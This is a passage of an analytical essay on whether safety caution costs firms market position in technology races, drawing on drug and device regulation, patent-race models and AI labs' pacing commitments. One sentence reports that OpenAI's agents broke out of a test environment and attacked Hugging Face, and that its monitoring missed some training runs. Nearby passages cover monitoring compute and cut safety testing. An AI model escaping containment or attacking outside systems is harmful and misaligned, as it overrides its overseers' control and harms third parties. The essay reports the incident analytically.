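# Does Caution Cost Market Position in Technology Races? Theory and Case Evidence

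## What it means for caution to cost a firm its position

A technology race is a contest in which two or more firms try to bring out the same kind of new product, each knowing that the others are close. Each firm must decide how much to test, what safeguards to build and how long to delay the product while it does so. A common defence of haste is that a firm that slows down for safety will lose its place to a rival that skips the work and launches sooner. Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers, software firms and developers of driverless cars could all make this argument, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now make it in public. If it is right, one firm's good intentions achieve little, and only a rule that binds every rival can give firms time for safety work. But if the argument is wrong, or holds only in some markets, a firm that cites its rivals may be skipping safety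 work that it could do and still compete.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the company wants. Earlier that year, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop development if its models advanced faster than its safety work. One executive explained, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that commitments by one firm made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly reserves the right in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, and to say so publicly.

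People who want the race to slow down use the same claim for the opposite purpose. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They concluded that the US government should support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Officials reason similarly about countries. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that American policymakers, like the labs, fear that a one-sided slowdown would give China the lead.

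In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that his company had set out to show that a firm can build carefully and succeed commercially. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. These statements can both be true, since a firm can give up some revenue or part of its lead and still succeed. Checking either one requires defining a lead and working out how much of it the firm gave up.

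### The terms

*Caution* here means time, money or capability that a firm gives up to lower the chance that its product does serious harm. *Delay* is narrower. It means the number of months by which a safety measure postpones a launch. A firm can be cautious without delaying a launch. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. This wait is caution whether or not it delays a launch, though Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer absurdly small.

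*Market position* is a firm's lasting share of sales or use. It differs from profit and technical lead, though people in a race tend to conflate the three. In Anthropic's essay, the "front-runner" is the lab with the most advanced technology, but a lab can lose that lead for a while and still keep its customers. Similarly, a pioneer whose patent has expired may still outsell every competitor while earning very little profit.

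The *leader* is the firm that is ahead or launches first, and a *follower* is one that is behind or launches later. *First-mover advantage* is the lasting gain in market share or profit that comes from launching first, other things equal. It usually has one of three sources: know-how that rivals cannot quickly copy, control of scarce resources such as good sites or suppliers, or customers who find switching inconvenient. Followers have advantages too, because they can copy the first mover's research, avoid its mistakes and sell to buyers who already know what the product is for. So each market has to be checked for a first-mover advantage, and some may not have one.

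A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event, such as a rival's breakthrough or a disaster, happens if it has not happened yet. Suppose a follower that has not yet launched has a 5% chance of launching each month. If the leader delays for two months, the follower's chance of launching in that time is just under 10%. If being overtaken this way ended the leader's long-run lead three times in ten, the delay would lower the leader's chance of keeping that lead by about three percentage points.

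Last, the *private failure cost* is the harm from a safety failure that falls on the firm that caused it, through compensation, fines, recalls, lost sales or a lower share price. It excludes harm to other people that costs the firm nothing.

### The profit test and the position test

"Caution costs us" can mean that it costs money or that it costs market share, and each meaning needs its own test. The profit test is that caution costs money when

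d·m + s·W > q·K

The left-hand side is the loss from being late, and the right-hand side is the expected saving from being safer. The values below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | months of delay | 2 |
| m | profit lost per month of delay | $50 million |
| s | fall in the chance of long-run leadership | 0.03 |
| W | value of long-run leadership | $4 billion |
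| q | fall in the chance of a serious failure | 0.04 |
| K | private failure cost | $6 billion |

A two-month delay at $50 million a month costs $100 million. It also carries a 3% chance of losing something worth $4 billion, an expected loss of $120 million, so the delay costs $220 million in all. The safety measure removes a 4% chance of a $6 billion loss, which is worth $240 million, so caution leaves the firm $20 million better off on average.

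The margin is thin and depends on numbers that no firm knows well. If the delay lowered the chance of leadership by 3.5 percentage points instead of 3, the two sides would be equal. Few people could justify an estimate of s to within half a point, yet s times W makes up more than half the cost of being late. A manager who says the firm cannot delay is usually, in effect, making a claim about s.

The profit lost during the delay belongs in m and the longer-run loss belongs in W, and no dollar should be counted in both. If the precautionary measure is itself expensive, as a large clinical trial is, its direct cost also goes on the left-hand side. The example leaves out this cost.

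The position test uses share points, meaning percentage points of the market. Caution costs a firm position when the share points it loses by being late exceed q times the share points it would lose in a failure. Suppose the firm loses 1.5 points on average by being late, as it would with a 3% chance of losing a leadership worth 50 points, and would lose 30 points in a serious failure. The safety measure then saves 0.04 × 30, or 1.2 points on average, so the same measure that earned the firm $20 million reduces its market share by an average of 0.3 points.

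The tests can disagree because a failure does not hurt profit and share in the same proportion. Fines and compensation can run to billions without driving any customers to rivals. A failure that frightens buyers away from the whole product category can ruin the firm's profits but leave its share of the smaller market about the same. Lateness can hurt share more than profit if the customers who go elsewhere were never very profitable. With the other numbers held fixed, caution raises expected profit once it lowers the chance of failure by about 3.7 percentage points, but it raises expected share only if the reduction is more than 5 points. Between those figures, caution increases expected profit but reduces expected share.

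The symbols help explain some of the AI companies' commitments. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model for safety if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and to continuing the delay until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This makes sense if s is close to zero for a firm far ahead and grows as the gap closes. Anthropic says it might also pause in other circumstances, but it promises less there. Amodei's case for a coordinated slowdown also depends on s. He argues that developers who slow down together need not sacrifice commercial advantage, since none overtakes another if they all wait. They may still lose the monthly profit in d·m.

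Both tests account only for the firm's interests. A safety measure can fail both and still be well worth having for everyone else, because K leaves out harm to other people. Failing the tests explains why a firm would resist the measure, but does not justify the resistance.

### Four questions for every case

Invented numbers can show how the tests work but not how real races turn out. For that one needs cases, and a case is of use only where someone can answer four questions about it:

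- What was the safety step? "The company took safety seriously" is no answer; a named trial, a redesign or a withheld release is.
- How much delay did it cause? Products run late for many reasons, and only the months due to the safety step count.
- What did rivals do in the meantime? They may have launched, waited, or run into the same problem.
- What happened to market share over the following years? A bad quarter after a late launch says little about a lasting position.

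Rivals' speed sometimes depends on the leader's, which is easy to overlook. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American AI firms slowed down, Chinese firms would too, because they would have weaker models to learn from and poorer methods to steal. If so, a two-month delay shortens the leader's lead by less than two months. This is a forecast by people who favour a slowdown, but the mechanism is plausible wherever followers rely partly on copying the leader.

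### The launch that did not happen

Even a well-documented case can't directly show how much caution hurt a firm's market position. That would require comparing what happened to the firm with what would have happened had it launched earlier without the safety step, which no one can observe. This missing counterfactual undermines claims that caution did no harm as much as claims that it did.

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on a stricter set of safeguards, aimed mainly at people who might use its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It did so without waiting for its rivals and, as Anthropic (2026) reported the following February, "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) could describe Anthropic as the firm winning the AI race. That outcome doesn't show whether the safeguards weakened its position. Without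 them, Anthropic might have been further ahead, or it might have suffered a scandal and fallen back, or lost business customers who liked the safeguards. Amodei's statement that the company gave up chunks of its lead also depends on a guess, however well informed, about the lead it would otherwise have had.

Anthropic revised its policy because it worried that if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This worry has even less historical support, and Anthropic concedes in the same passage that "this situation has not yet arisen". The worry may still be justified, and Anthropic thinks the situation is likely enough to plan for, but it remains a prediction rather than an observed effect of caution.

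The gap also biases judgement inside a firm. Managers can count the months they lose to a safety step and see a rival launch, but they cannot see a disaster that the step prevented. Even a measure that works perfectly therefore seems to them to have no benefit.

The people best placed to estimate the unseen launch are also seldom neutral about it. A firm that resists a delay gains from a high estimate of s. A firm that is ahead may gain from a slowdown that holds everyone in place, and Karpf stresses that the company calling for one is in the lead. These interests don't make either firm wrong, but they are a reason to prefer evidence that doesn't depend on the firms' own claims, such as a launch date announced before the safety problem came up, or a rule that restricted some firms but not others.

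### Cases chosen for their endings

Famous cases are also a biased sample. People retell the stories of firms that rushed and were ruined, and of firms that hesitated and lost their market, because those stories have a moral. Firms that rushed without suffering for it, or took an extra two months and were fine, make dull stories and drop out of the record.

The numbers from the profit test show how badly this can mislead. If 100 firms all skip the safety step in the example, on average four suffer a serious failure that the step would have prevented, and the other 96 are two months early and unharmed. A book about disasters would include only the four, and its readers would think haste is nearly always disastrous. A survey of managers would consist mostly of the 96, who would truthfully say that haste had done them no harm. Neither the book nor the survey would reveal that skipping the step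 slightly lowered every firm's expected profit.

People also tend to remember successful firms as the first in their markets, even when they weren't. Book Stacks Unlimited began selling books online in 1992, and Barnes & Noble later bought it. Amazon opened in 1995, which was still early, and it is now an easy example of the value of being early. A list of pioneers drawn from the firms people still remember will make pioneers look more successful than they were. Statistical studies can avoid some of this bias by counting the forgotten entrants too.

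The best way to limit bias when studying a single case is to choose it because a firm took a safety step in a close race, and only then find out who won. Few well-known cases were found this way. A famous case can still show that something is possible, for instance that a late firm can recover its share, or that one failure can hurt a firm more than years of delay would have. Estimating how often these things happen requires counts that include the unremarkable cases.

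## How to measure the delay a safety measure causes

In the profit test, d is the number of months of delay that a safety measure causes. It is usually less than the time the safety work took, because a firm does much of its work in parallel and a launch has to wait only for whatever finishes last.

### The critical path

A project's *critical path* is the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another, and its length sets the launch date. A task off the path has *slack*, meaning it can finish somewhat late without delaying anything else. Safety work with enough slack costs money but doesn't delay the launch, whereas each extra day of safety work on the critical path postpones the launch by a day.

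Suppose a firm needs 20 weeks to prepare its factory and would launch in week 20 without safety testing. The test takes eight weeks and requires a finished prototype, so the delay depends on when the engineers finish the prototype.

| Prototype ready | Test ends | Factory ready | Launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 10 | Week 18 | Week 20 | Week 20 | None |
| Week 15 | Week 23 | Week 20 | Week 23 | 3 weeks |
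| Week 20 | Week 28 | Week 20 | Week 28 | 8 weeks |

The firm runs the same test at the same price in every row, but the test delays it by eight weeks only in the last row.

Slack disappears when the rest of the project speeds up. If the firm cut its factory preparation to 16 weeks, the test that ends in week 18 would delay the launch by two weeks, even though the test hadn't changed. AI developers may be heading this way. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents now produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. If agents speed up everything except the safety tests, tests that used to cause no delay will start to hold up launches.

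### How caution takes time and saves it

Caution can add to the critical path in four ways. First, a firm may have to wait for results, and money does little to shorten the wait. A trial with six months of follow-up takes at least six months. Second, safety work may divert staff or equipment from the product. The delay then shows up in other tasks, so it is hard to spot on a schedule. Third, if a test finds a fault, the firm has to redesign the product and often test it again, so a plan that sets aside eight weeks for testing is realistic only if the product passes. Fourth, when an outside body reviews the product, the firm no longer controls the pace.

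Testing also saves time when it finds faults while they are still quick to fix. Suppose the test that delays the launch by three weeks has a one in four chance of catching a fault that would otherwise be found on the production line and take 12 weeks longer to fix. The test then saves three weeks on average, so the expected net delay is zero.

Caution can save time after launch too, by preventing recalls and other stoppages. Stoppages don't change the launch date, so sales lost to them belong in K, the private failure cost. A firm that also subtracted the time saved from d would count the same benefit twice.

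### Operation Warp Speed

A firm that can't shorten its safety work may still be able to do other tasks at the same time. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up covid-19 vaccines, paid firms to do this on a huge scale. Vaccine trials have three phases, each usually larger than the last, and firms normally study the results of one phase before starting the next. Two companies said in GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, that they wait partly for financial reasons. Later phases cost the most, and earlier ones help show whether they are worth paying for, so some of the waiting in a normal schedule protects the firm's money more than it protects patients.

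In 2020 the firms overlapped the phases and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Research started in January, the first trials began by the end of March, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised two vaccines for emergency use in December.

| | Normal practice | Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Whole development | Often ten years or more | Under a year from the sequencing of the virus to authorisation |
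| Review between phases 2 and 3, at one firm | About 6 months | 3 weeks |
| Safety follow-up at the FDA's decision | At least 6 months | Median of about 2 months |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | During the trials |

The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. It ordered from six partners in parallel, and IFP's *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* describes the extra spending on redundancy as a way of buying speed. Private firms took risks too. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's scientific head, told BioCentury that Pfizer bore all the financial risk of its own vaccine, and that the government mainly contributed by making that risk worth taking.

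Overlap explains only part of the time saved, because the firms also launched with less evidence than usual. The shorter follow-up is the clearest example, though the FDA says that most adverse events appear within about six weeks. At least half of the companies started human trials before they had finished certain animal studies, and relied on data from similar vaccines or ran the studies alongside the trials. All six still collected safety data from a small group of volunteers before starting large trials.

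A firm without public money must decide whether to risk its own by manufacturing during the trials. Suppose that this overlap brings the launch forward by two months, each worth $50 million, but that the firm must scrap $200 million of stock if the product fails. The firm gains the $100 million only if the product succeeds, so overlap pays if the chance of failure is below one in three. If the chance is one in four, the expected gain is $75 million and the expected waste is $50 million.

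### Outside review and the first firm

The vaccine makers also had the advantage of guidance, published by the FDA in June 2020, on what the agency wanted from them. Makers of new kinds of medical device often have to apply without such guidance. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, compared how many months the first firm in a product category and later firms waited between application and approval. Her sample covers 847 approved high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, in 249 categories, with applications filed between 1977 and 2007. She controlled for firm, medical specialty, year, priority status and each firm's experience with the FDA.

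The first firm in a category waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the first follower. Stern counted a device as the first follower only if it was submitted after the pioneer had won approval. Firms that came second or later faced no clear penalty. For drugs, she found the opposite pattern, as each later place in the queue added about 2% to the review time. Her published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same 7.2 months for devices.

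Unfamiliar technology seems to explain little of the extra time it takes to approve the first device in a category. The FDA had been approving implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, for more than a decade when it put some modified designs into new categories. The first devices in those categories still took longer to approve. Among cardiovascular devices generally, the novelty of a device's technology did not help predict its approval time once Stern accounted for whether it was the first in its category.

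The FDA initially lacked an agreed way to judge the evidence. It published its criteria for drug-coated stents, tubes that hold arteries open, only in 2008, after it had received applications for five such devices and approved four. In this and similar cases, approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the criteria were published. That estimate is based on only 64 devices, 15 of them from after publication, so its exact size deserves little weight.

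Outside review can penalise pioneers in particular because the first applicant and the reviewer have to work out together what counts as proof, and later applicants can copy the answer. In an extreme case that Stern cites, Acorn Cardiovascular thought in 2002 that it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. A review without settled criteria shortens the leader's lead, whereas an internal test of the same length would slow a leader and a follower about equally if both ran it.

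The extra wait rarely eliminates a pioneer's lead. The pioneers in Stern's study had the market to themselves for 3.8 years on average, and the extra wait equaled about 16% of that time. Stern roughly estimates the loss at 8% of a device's lifetime revenue, based on one large company's sales.

It is less clear whether shorter reviews make products less safe. *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices* (Stern, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) found that high-risk devices with shorter reviews were more likely to have reports of adverse events. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers) found no rise in severe adverse events after the FDA eased its rules for some devices. But publishing the criteria earlier shortens the review without removing a test.

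### Testing AI models before release

Debates about AI testing have tended to focus on its price. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a good set of pre-release tests cost around $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini. Wilson concluded that testing was too cheap to slow innovation.

That estimate is already out of date. The cost of running frontier-level models on standard benchmarks has risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). If Wilson's test bill had grown at those rates for two years, it would now be between $2 million and $76 million, or 0.2% to 7.6% of the $1 billion training run she expected by 2027. The top of this range is probably too high, because part of the bill pays for people rather than computing. Costs also vary widely between models. In April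 2025, one run of a difficult benchmark cost an estimated $1,265 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $9 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025).

There seems to be no public 2026 figure that matches Wilson's ratio. The nearest is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which puts the computing used for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. Monitoring continues throughout training and internal use, so this figure can't be used to estimate the resources needed for pre-release tests. But it makes it hard to argue that safety work as a whole takes almost no resources.

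Even an accurate price would not settle Wilson's point, because a cheap test can be slow. If each month of delay costs a firm $50 million, a $235,000 test that delays a launch by eight weeks costs it over $90 million. AI tests can easily delay a launch, since the final ones need a nearly finished model. One developer's rules, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provide for repeating evaluations when a model "nears or completes training".

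Developers under pressure have shortened their safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relays an April 2025 Financial Times report, which cited eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given its testers only days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The cut didn't necessarily save OpenAI six months per launch, since it may have been doing other necessary work on GPT-4 during testing.

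In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. On 7 August it had determined that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, and it began releasing the model about four weeks later. TechSpot reported that the company had slowed Astra's release, but the length of the delay can't be calculated without the date on which Astra would otherwise have launched. The pause postponed the launch by two weeks only if that training was on the critical path, and OpenAI might have needed much of the four weeks anyway.

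### Delays put down to the wrong cause

Delays are often blamed on safety measures that didn't cause them. High-risk medical devices approved between 2000 and 2011 reached the American market, where review is stricter, an average of 43 months after the European one, according to BCG's *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012). Yet American patients got innovative high-risk devices as soon as patients in Europe's four largest markets, or sooner, according to a study by Basu and Hassenplug reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. European patients generally had to wait for decisions on reimbursement, so earlier approval there often didn't bring earlier access. American firms face a similar wait. Researchers at Stanford found a median of nearly six years between the authorisation of novel devices and diagnostics and their coverage by Medicare, the public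 insurance scheme for older people, RAPS (2023) reported.

Delay caused by a safety failure can also be mistaken for delay caused by caution. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems in 2026 had brought "great cost and delays". It did much of this work after its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. If better safeguards would have prevented the attack, some of the delay resulted from too little caution earlier.

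Measurements can also miss delays that safety did cause. When a firm moves engineers to safety work, their old tasks finish late, and managers may record the delay as an ordinary engineering problem. Approval times also leave out products that a firm abandoned or never began. Stern found that among makers of cardiovascular devices, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. This is consistent with such firms avoiding new categories because they can't afford the wait. A firm that stays out for this reason loses its chance to be first, but the FDA's records show no delay.

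## How to tell whether a short lead decides the race

Once a firm knows how many months a safety measure will delay it, it needs to estimate how that delay will affect its chance of long-run leadership. This effect is s in the profit test. Economists have studied it mainly through models of *patent races*, contests in which the first firm to finish takes all or most of the prize. In some of these models, a one-month delay lowers the leader's chance of winning by a few percentage points, while in others it loses the leader the whole prize. The size of the effect depends on how research progress accumulates, how much rivals can see of each other's progress and whether the prize is big enough for two firms.

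### Races without memory

The earliest models come from Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). Lee and Wilde, and then Reinganum, developed them over the next three years. In these models, each firm's hazard rate depends on its current effort but not on how long it has been working. If the firm's rate is h1 and its rival's is h2, the firm wins with probability h1/(h1 + h2).

Suppose both rates are 0.10 a month, so that each firm wins half the time. If one firm works 10% more slowly throughout, its rate falls to 0.09 and its chance of winning to 0.09/0.19, or 47.4%. If it instead stops for a month and a half, the rival has a 13.9% chance of finishing during the pause. Otherwise the odds are even when the firm resumes, so the firm's overall chance of winning is half of 86.1%, or about 43%. Either way, the firm loses roughly five percentage points for each month of work it gives up.

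The cost of the same standstill falls as the rival gets slower.

| Firm's hazard rate | Rival's hazard rate | Chance of winning, no pause | Chance with a 1.5-month pause | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 43.0% | 7.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% | 69.6% | 5.4 |
| 0.18 | 0.02 | 90% | 87.3% | 2.7 |

A short pause lowers a firm's chance of winning by roughly the rival's hazard rate times the length of the pause times the firm's original chance of winning. If discoveries are rare, with both firms' hazard rates at 0.01 a month, the pause lowers the firm's chance by 0.7 percentage points.

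But these models don't account for a lead. A firm that has worked for five years has the same chance of finishing tomorrow as an equally well-funded firm that started this morning. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, concluded that they aren't really models of races. The models also treat the two firms' luck as independent. If both firms are working through the same problem, and neither knows how much work it will take, the one that is behind has little chance of finishing first unless it catches up. The formula therefore suits rivals trying different approaches better than rivals taking the same one.

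### How a small head start can end the race

In the first model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research, and both firms learn at the same fixed speed. One firm alone could profit from the research, but two firms that both raced to the end would lose money. Under these conditions, even the smallest head start drives the follower out. This is an extreme form of *preemption*, which means moving early to stop a rival from moving first.

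An invented example shows why. Each firm needs ten months of research before it has any chance of success, and then has a hazard rate of 0.10 a month. Research costs $10 million a month and the prize is $250 million. A firm on its own would take 20 months on average and make $50 million. Two firms that started together would each win half the time, spend $150 million on average and lose $25 million. Now let one firm start a month before the other. The reasoning runs backwards from a date at which the leader is sure to stay:

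1. After just under two months, the leader has so little research left to pay for that finishing is worthwhile even if the follower never quits. Nothing can drive it out from then on.
2. On that date the follower is a month less experienced. It would lose about $24 million on average by racing to the end, so it quits.
3. Shortly before that date, the leader would still lose money in a long contest. But it knows that the follower is about to quit, so it stays. The follower can work this out too, and has no reason to pay for the extra days.
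4. The same argument applies to the day before, and to every earlier day, so the follower never starts.

If the follower raced to the end, it would win 45% of the time. It stays out because that chance is too low to justify its costs and it can never get ahead.

The model can't represent a pause directly, because a firm that stops has left the race for good. But a safety step that everyone knows about in advance works like a later start. If the leader has a one-month lead and must spend three weeks on safety, it is still ahead and drives the follower out. If the step takes five weeks, the firms change places and the original leader has to quit. So s, the drop in the leader's chance of winning, goes from zero to one when the delay exceeds the lead.

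This result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If the prize in the example were $350 million, the follower could expect a profit and would enter. The leader's extra month would then give it a 55% chance of winning, and a safety step that used up the month would reduce that chance to 50%. A firm that says a month's delay would be fatal should therefore be able to explain why its market can't support two firms.

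### How a follower can get ahead

Preemption also fails if the follower can *leapfrog*, meaning pass the leader in expected progress. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In the first, research has two stages, such as finding a workable idea and then turning it into a product. The follower, though less experienced, may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. Its chance of winning then jumps, and the former leader may drop out.

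With a prize of $250 million, a second-stage hazard rate of 0.10 and monthly costs of $10 million, being alone in the second stage is worth $150 million. Sharing it with a rival is worth $75 million to each firm. The hope of reaching the second stage alone can keep a follower in a race that would be unprofitable if both firms were certain to stay to the end. Depending on the numbers, the follower may still quit at the start, or race until a certain date and then quit. If it stays in, a pause hurts the leader less than under strict preemption, because the lead was never secure and the leader can win it back.

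The second way depends on secrecy. Each firm chooses in every period whether to rest, advance one step or sprint two steps, and sees its rival's choice only afterwards. Sprinting costs more than twice as much as a single step. A follower two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader then advances one step at a time, which is cheaper. A follower one step behind may sprint in the hope that the leader is not sprinting. If the firms are level and near enough to the end, both sprint.

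Suppose the prize is worth 100, a step costs 4 and a sprint costs 10. The leader needs one more step to finish and the follower needs two. In equilibrium the leader still sprints 80% of the time to guard against being caught. The follower sprints 12% of the time, otherwise quits, and wins about one race in a hundred. If the leader unexpectedly rested for one period, it would lose the prize 12% of the time. If it announced the rest beforehand, the follower would certainly sprint, because spending 10 would win it the prize of 100.

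So how much a pause hurts a firm's position can depend on whether rivals know about it, which is a problem for firms that want to make their safety commitments public. Followers have less opportunity to leapfrog when firms learn about each other faster. Halving the delay in observing a rival also halves the largest deficit at which a follower still competes, and with no delay the model returns to preemption. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study the opposite case, in which firms have private information that changes as their innovations improve.

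### Level races and wide leads

Rivals also adjust how hard they work. Christopher Harris and John Vickers first studied this in a race without luck, in which the firms take turns to advance. They found that one firm usually has a large enough advantage to proceed as if its rival didn't exist. That advantage can come from being closer to the finish, valuing the prize more, being more patient or doing research more efficiently. If it is large enough, the firm could pause for a while without giving its rival a reason to compete again.

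Adding luck makes the change more gradual. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Vickers had earlier calculated each firm's effort in a three-stage race where running costs rise with the square of a firm's hazard rate. His figures make it possible to estimate how much a brief pause would hurt a firm at different points in the race. The estimates below assume that the rival's effort stays the same and that the hazard rate is 0.10 a month when both firms are on the last stage.

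| Stages left for the firm | Stages left for its rival | Chance of winning | Points lost per month of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.1 |

A firm loses most from a pause when it is level with its rival on the last stage, where the race is again memoryless. It loses less than a quarter as much if the rival is one stage behind, and almost nothing if the rival is two behind. The table also supports doing safety work early, because a firm that pauses while level with its rival with three stages left loses about a quarter as much as it would on the last stage.

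The rival might also slow down during a pause. In the two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985), each firm's best response to a slower rival is to slow down a little itself, since it has less to fear. A pause therefore hurts the leader less than the table suggests, whereas in the race with secret sprints an announced pause has the opposite effect. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, both firms also speed up when the follower catches up, so a leader that pauses long enough to be caught faces a harder race afterwards.

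In other models, the follower works harder than the leader. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) assumes that past research keeps contributing to a firm's chance of success, so a firm that knows a lot can ease off. In one example, the follower starts with no knowledge against a leader with a lot of it. The follower outspends the leader throughout and narrows the gap, but the leader still wins about 72% of the time. The follower always outspends the leader when the hazard rate of success rises in proportion to knowledge. When knowledge has increasing returns, the follower outspends the leader at every point of the race in only 13% of the computed cases.

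If leads shrink like this, some of the lead that a pause uses up would have disappeared anyway. But a firm that stopped research completely would also lose knowledge as staff left, about 2% over six weeks at the 20% annual rate in Doraszelski's main examples. A safety pause that delays only the launch would avoid most of that loss.

The evidence on effort is mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025) ran patent races in a laboratory and found that players tried hardest when tied, and that leaders tried harder than followers, as Harris and Vickers predicted. Studies of real industries that Doraszelski cites, including one of disk-drive makers, found that firms that were behind made more effort. The laboratory result comes from a game with fixed rules and a known finish line, so it is weak evidence of which pattern to expect in a particular industry.

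### Incumbents and entrants

A firm that already sells a product may be willing to spend more on the race than a newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why in 1982. Suppose a monopolist earns 90, but each firm would earn 40 if an entrant won the patent for a competing product. These proportions come from a standard model in which two identical firms choose how much to sell. Winning is worth 40 to the entrant and 50 to the incumbent, whose profit would otherwise fall from 90 to 40. The incumbent can therefore outbid the entrant, and may do so even if it never uses the patent.

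An incumbent in this position can pay more than an entrant to make up time after a safety pause, but three objections to the argument may limit this advantage. Salant pointed out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) that the argument assumes firms can't sell patents. If they can, an entrant that is better at research wins the race, since it can sell the patent to the incumbent afterwards. Vickers thought competition authorities would usually block a sale that preserved a monopoly, so he gave this objection little weight in practice.

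The number of routes into the market matters more. If either of two patents would let the entrant in, the incumbent must win both to keep it out. That would mean spending 80 to protect 50, so the incumbent is better off letting the entrant in. An incumbent can't count on outspending its rivals after a pause if they have several ways to build a competing product.

Reinganum's 1983 objection applies to innovations that replace the old product entirely. When the date of discovery is uncertain, an incumbent that works faster also brings forward the end of its existing profits. The entrant has no such profits to lose, so it invests more and is more likely to win. An incumbent that pauses also keeps earning from its old product, while an entrant that pauses has no such income. In the profit test, this lowers the incumbent's m, the profit lost per month of delay.

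### What the models leave out

In most of these models, the loser gets nothing. If second place also has value, the cost of a pause depends on the difference in value between first and second place. The 1.5-month standstill in a race between equal firms lowers the pausing firm's chance of winning by seven percentage points. If first place is worth $4 billion, that standstill costs the firm about $280 million when second place is worth nothing, but only about $56 million when second place is worth $3.2 billion. W in the profit test should therefore be the difference in value between first and second place. A firm that uses the value of the whole market instead will overestimate the cost of caution.

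Doraszelski shows that imitation can turn a race into a waiting game. If the loser can copy the discovery at once and for free, each firm would rather let the other do the work. A firm that pauses then loses no market position, though the pause may still delay profits for both.

In the models, the product is also equally good whenever it arrives, so a firm gains nothing by taking time to improve it. The models include no harm from the product, so a firm that wins with a dangerous one collects the full prize and loses nothing if it fails.

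Adding a risk of failure changes the decision. Suppose a firm that skips the safety step might lose the whole prize after winning it, and the 1.5-month standstill would remove this risk. With both hazard rates at 0.10, the firm wins half the time if it rushes and 43% of the time if it pauses. Pausing gives it the better chance of winning and keeping the prize if the risk of failure is above 13.9%, which is the rival's chance of finishing during the pause. If the rival's hazard rate were 0.02, the firm should pause for any risk above 3%.

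## How to tell whether a later, better product can win

Most real products keep improving while firms hold them back, unlike those in patent-race models, and a firm that launches an early version may soon face a better one. Buyers know this and sometimes wait. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. In 1968 it accounted for only 12.2% of the country's steel capacity. According to Hoppe's survey, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002), Doraszelski suggests that steelmakers were waiting for the furnace to improve.

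If safety work makes a product more attractive to buyers, delaying the launch to do it might win customers instead of losing them. Economists study this possibility with *timing games*, in which each firm decides only when to launch. The value of leading at a given date is the total profit, discounted to the present, of a firm that launches first on that date and whose rival then responds as best it can. The value of following is the rival's total profit.

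### Why firms rush, and when they don't

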